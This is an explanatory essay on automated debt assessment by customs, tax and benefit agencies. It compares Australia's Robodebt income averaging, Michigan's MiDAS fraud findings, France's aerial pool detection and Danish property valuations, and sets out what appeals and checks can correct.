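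Without a guarantee, an importer with enough cash can pay the $2,000, collect the shirts and appeal afterwards, as long as customs doesn't treat payment as consent. In India's *Century Metal* case, the importer needed a Supreme Court judgment to stop a forced letter of consent from counting as a waiver.

### What an appeal must be able to change

Article 11 of the WTO agreement gives the importer and anyone else liable for the duty a right of appeal. The first appeal may go to an office within customs, so a body such as Ghana's review panel is acceptable at that stage, but national law must also provide an appeal to a court. The decision must come with written reasons. The appeal must be "without penalty", so customs can't fine an importer for bringing it. Court fees and lawyers' bills don't count as penalties.

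The article doesn't specify how closely the court must examine the value. A court could check only whether the officer consulted the right system and copied the right figure, in which case a $10 valuation of $4 shirts would survive every appeal. An appeal helps the importer only if the court can examine the bank records and comparable sales, and either set the value itself or order customs to do so without treating the model's figure as a lower limit. The panel inside customs needs the same powers. It will hear far more of these cases than any judge, because most disputes over a few hundred dollars will never reach a court.

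## Tax and benefit agencies that let computed figures set debts

Tax and benefit agencies have let software set debts for far more people than customs agencies have. Some of these systems issue millions of bills a year with little complaint, while others have ended in mass refunds and lawsuits. The outcome depends largely on whether the software calculates a debt from established facts or must first infer them.

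### Calculating a debt and inferring a fact

An agency calculates a debt when it applies a legal rule to facts it already has. If customs accepts the declared $4,000 for the shirts, software can multiply that by the 20% duty rate to get a bill of $800. An agency infers a fact when it concludes something is true without having observed it, for example that these shirts cost $10 a kilogram because other shirts did. The software then uses the inferred price, and the resulting $2,000 bill looks as exact as the $800 one.

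Anyone can find a mistake in a calculation by redoing it. But an inference can be wrong even if the arithmetic is right, and only evidence about the shirts or the payment will reveal that error.

Automated assessment of a simple tax return is close to pure calculation. The employer reports what it paid, the employee confirms or corrects the figure, and software applies the tax rates. German law allows this unless there is reason for an official to look at the case, and pre-filled returns in Denmark and Sweden work in much the same way. The tax office has to trust the employer's report, but the employer knows what it paid and usually gains nothing by misreporting it. The employee can also check the figure against a payslip. An importer's declared price is less reliable because the importer gains by understating it.

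The distinction also depends on what the law requires. Dividing a year's pay by 26 is a calculation if the statute spreads annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, but only a guess if the statute uses what somebody earned in a particular fortnight, as Australia's benefits law did.

### Robodebt's averaged fortnights

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a largely automated scheme to recover overpaid benefits, which became known as Robodebt. People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit fell as those earnings rose. Employers reported pay separately to the tax office, often only as a total for the year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme averaged the annual pay over the fortnights, compared the average with what the person had reported, and invited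 the person to rebut the inference that they had under-reported. If they failed to, the department demanded repayment.

Suppose a benefit is worth A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She draws the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

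| For each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging implies |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$75 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

In general, if *Y* is the year's pay, *y*ₜ the earnings reported for fortnight *t* and *b* the benefit due on a given income, then

alleged debt = Σ [*b*(*y*ₜ) − *b*(*Y*/26)]

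where the sum covers the fortnights in which the person drew the benefit. If she had drawn it all year and it fell at a constant rate, the errors would cancel out. But people mostly claim income support when they are earning little, so averaging moves pay from the fortnights when they worked into those when they didn't, where it creates a debt. A customs agency that applies a benchmark only to low declarations has a similar problem, since the benchmark can raise an honest importer's duty but never lower it.

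Irregular earnings were normal among the people affected. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, only around 5% of people on the main unemployment and student benefits had a stable income over the year. Among those with variable incomes, more than 80% had periods when their income differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

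### Deanna Amato's debt of A$1.48

The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), filed in Deanna Amato's test case, gives the clearest account of a single Robodebt. Amato earned A$24,811 at a café in the 2011–12 financial year. She became a full-time student in February 2012 and applied for a student benefit in March. In June she reported her earnings for each fortnight since 21 March, and the department made its first payment, backdated to 4 April.

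The department divided A$24,811 by 366 days and multiplied by 14, which gave A$949.05 a fortnight. It replaced the earnings she had reported for seven fortnights with this figure and concluded that she owed A$2,924.28, plus a penalty of A$291.10. Even without the penalty, this was more than the A$2,882.20 it had paid her for that period, partly because it had included a fortnight for which it had paid her nothing.

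Amato didn't know about this, because the letters went to an address she had left in 2014. In February 2018 a compliance officer left her two phone messages and, 53 minutes after the second, decided to apply the averaged income. The department later took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. She found out from her accountant in January 2019.

An officer decided this case after checking Amato's file and trying to reach her. But the manual let the officer use only averaged tax data or verified income, and the earnings she had reported counted as verified only if she confirmed them in a conversation. Nobody reached her, so the averaged figure stood. It was a presumption on the scale of authority used earlier for customs.

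After Amato complained, another officer did a quality check, noticed the wrongly included fortnight and reduced the debt to A$2,504.42. The check left the averaging in place, so it could correct the calculation but not the false inference.

In July 2019, a month after Amato sued, the department used its legal powers to request records from the café and her bank. The café answered within a week. The new figures showed an overpayment of A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpayments of A$486.64 in two others. The department waived the A$1.48 and returned the money it had taken.

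### Old payslips and unanswered letters

Before Robodebt, the department had used the same kind of mismatch to choose cases for review. Each year officers examined about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and contacted employers if necessary. Robodebt used the employer's figure, previously a reason to ask questions, as a basis for the debt itself. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces at length an overview of this change from the public inquiry into the scheme.

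The plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year as officers had previously reviewed. The inquiry thought the earlier reviews had probably recovered most of the overpaid money. The additional cases were therefore less likely to involve real debts, for the same reason that false alarms become more common when a customs threshold is applied to mostly honest importers. But the government treated discrepancies as debts when it forecast the savings.

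Recipients had to disprove those debts, sometimes with five-year-old payslips, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients didn't want a former boss to know they had claimed benefits. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the first letters to push people towards the website. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report, concludes that the department had largely outsourced the checking to recipients, which had significantly affected accuracy.

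In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact after receiving a letter. The department could therefore expect to use averaging on most of the rest, including people who had never seen the letter. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging on 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online version of the scheme.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. While the scheme was running, a minister could have cited that A$751 million as proof that it worked, much as Ghana's government cites the revenue Publican assessed.

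### The end of the scheme and the settlements

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with benefits law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. After newspapers reported many complaints in early 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and found the scheme consistent with the law. In its 2026 report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

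Individual appeals didn't stop the scheme either. A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but as Beach notes, the government carried on. Only in November 2019, shortly before the hearing in Amato's case, did it concede that the averaged debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund had all been unlawful. The court made orders by consent. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the order stated that the decision-maker "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" in the amount claimed.

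The government's 2017 legal advice had defended averaging as a last resort when a recipient supplied no information. This has some merit, since an agency can't leave a case open whenever someone ignores its letters. But the department could have asked the café what it paid her, and a person's silence isn't evidence of what she earned in a particular fortnight. Parliament could have changed the law to assess benefits on averaged pay, but it would then have had to openly defend a retrospective rule that charges people for having worked earlier in the year.

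The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. For automated decisions, it called for a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how the process works, and publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. Publishing the rules would have been especially useful for Robodebt, because an expert can see without any personal data that dividing a year's pay by 26 doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

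Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, approved a first compensation settlement of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen, which supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about whether it was. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025 without admitting liability. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs.

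Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Eligible people who lost money to the scheme can take a fixed A$1,750 or apply for an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of individually assessed payments, about nine years after the scheme ended.

Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025) puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. That sum seems to include debts the government cancelled before anyone paid them. The two settlements and the refund of the A$751 million the government collected come to about A$1.4 billion, still nearly twice what the scheme brought in.

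### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency went further, using software to infer dishonesty as well as earnings. It introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Employers reported wages by quarter, and when their records conflicted with a claim, the system could spread the wages evenly over the quarter's weeks. A worker who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including those in which she claimed benefits.

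The system sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire about the discrepancy, often to online accounts they no longer used. If they didn't answer within about ten days, or chose the wrong answer, it could issue a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the benefits in question, on top of repayment, so a claimant who had received $3,000 might owe $15,000 before interest. The agency collected by seizing tax refunds and wages.

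The most often quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, of which 20,965 were wrong. A fuller review in 2017 found errors in about 85% of roughly 40,000 fully automated findings, and in 44% of some 22,600 findings that involved staff. Both reviews covered only people the agency had already accused of fraud, so neither rate applies to unemployment claims in general. Claimants wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have owed money, since people can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

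The error rate was much lower in cases involving staff, although those cases may have been different from the start. Staff still wrongly accused thousands of people. It is hard to establish from a wage record whether a claimant meant to deceive the agency, and a person reading the same record isn't much better placed to do so than a computer.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year, and a court gave it final approval in early 2024.

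### French pools and Danish houses

France's tax authority also uses software to infer facts, but an official checks them before anyone receives a bill. Its Foncier innovant ("innovative land tax") project uses image recognition to find swimming pools and buildings on aerial photographs, and compares them with the property records. Owners must declare a pool because it raises the rental value on which local property tax is based. In a trial in nine départements, the project found more than 20,000 undeclared pools and brought in about €10 million. The authority then extended it to the rest of mainland France.

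Press reports in 2022 put the software's early error rate at about 30%, partly because it mistook solar panels for pools. An official checks the image and the records before the authority writes to the owner, who can then declare the pool or explain that there isn't one. Some mistakes will get past the official, who may see only a blue rectangle, but the owner can correct them with a photograph and doesn't have to prove what happened in a particular fortnight five years ago.

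Denmark's property valuations are a harder case, because the tax can't work without estimates. Homeowners pay tax each year on the value of their home and land, but most homes haven't been sold recently, so there is no current price to look up. In 2013 the national audit office criticised the existing valuations as inaccurate. The government froze them and spent years building a new system, which estimates values from sales of comparable homes and public data about each property.

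The new system's provisional valuations, published in September 2023, included some absurd figures, such as very different land values for neighbouring plots. The valuations still became the basis for tax from January 2024. Owners couldn't appeal against a provisional valuation and had to wait for the final one, after which the tax authority would correct the tax. In 2025 the valuation agency was still issuing final valuations for earlier years, and many owners were still paying on provisional figures.

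Danish law allows for error by charging tax on only 80% of the valuation. If a house is worth 3 million kroner and the model values it at 3.6 million, the owner pays tax on 2.88 million. The discount protects owners from being taxed on more than their house is worth, as long as the valuation is no more than 25% too high. The EU's lowest acceptable price uses a bigger discount for a similar purpose. Before a final valuation, the Danish agency also sends owners the data it intends to use so they can correct them. Owners know the size of their house, and correcting a wrong figure is far easier than disputing the model's valuation.

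A Danish valuation is plainly an inference, but the law makes estimated market value the basis of the tax, so the agency isn't substituting the estimate for some other fact that the law requires. The distinction between calculation and inference therefore doesn't determine whether a system is legitimate. Critics can still object to the quality of the model, the long wait for final figures or the tax itself. In Robodebt, by contrast, the agency used average income in place of the actual fortnightly income on which entitlement depended, so even a perfectly accurate average would have been the wrong basis for a debt.

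### What the checks could find

| System | What the software inferred | Who had to prove or disprove it | Check before the bill | How errors surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tax returns | Little, if the employer's report is right | The taxpayer could correct the report | Officials for doubtful cases | Taxpayers compared the bill with payslips |
| Robodebt | Earnings in each fortnight | The recipient | None, or an officer using averaged data | Complaints, press reports and lawsuits |
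| MiDAS | Earnings and intent to deceive | The claimant | Often none | Lawsuits and later reviews |
| Foncier innovant | An undeclared pool or building | The tax office first, then the owner | An official looked at the image | The official's check or the owner's reply |
| Danish valuations | A home's market value | The owner | Owners could correct data before a final valuation | Owners compared valuations |

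Officials took part in Amato's case and in thousands of Michigan's mistakes, so an official's involvement doesn't distinguish the good systems from the bad ones. The French official has a photograph that usually shows whether the software was right, but Amato's officer could not have found a payslip in the department's databases.

Errors also surfaced at different stages. A French official can discard a wrongly detected pool in minutes, before the owner has heard about it. Australia's recipients found their errors one at a time, often after the department had collected the money, and it could correct one debt while still using averages for everyone else. A customs agency could do the same if it refunded only the importers who appealed and left the benchmark unchanged. If several appeals succeed on the same ground, the agency should therefore review the method and the bills of importers who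 didn't appeal.

### Importers with invoices, and some with forged ones

Customs has a better reason than a benefits agency to make people prove their figures. The shirt importer bought the goods recently, and businesses expect to keep records of their purchases. Customs also cannot compel a foreign factory to produce its records, as Amato's department could compel the café to produce its wage records.

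The factory may also be helping the importer to cheat. An employer normally has no reason to lie for a former waitress, so its records can settle a dispute about her earnings. But a supplier who wrote a false invoice for $4 a kilogram will probably confirm it if customs asks. If customs applied the remedy for Robodebt and had to accept every invoice unless it could prove the true price, importers could more easily use false invoices to underpay duty.

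In another respect, the customs inference is weaker than Robodebt's, because a customs benchmark doesn't start from the importer's own payments. In Amato's case, the department had the right total income for the year but assigned it to the wrong fortnights. Customs also can't argue, as Denmark could, that no price exists, because the goods have just been sold.

The meaning of an importer's silence also depends on when customs asks. An importer who doesn't answer while 1,000 kg of shirts are waiting in the port has probably received the question and has good reason to reply. If customs asks two years after releasing the goods, the importer may have moved, closed the business or lost the bank records. Customs should at least find out whether the importer received the question before treating silence as an admission.
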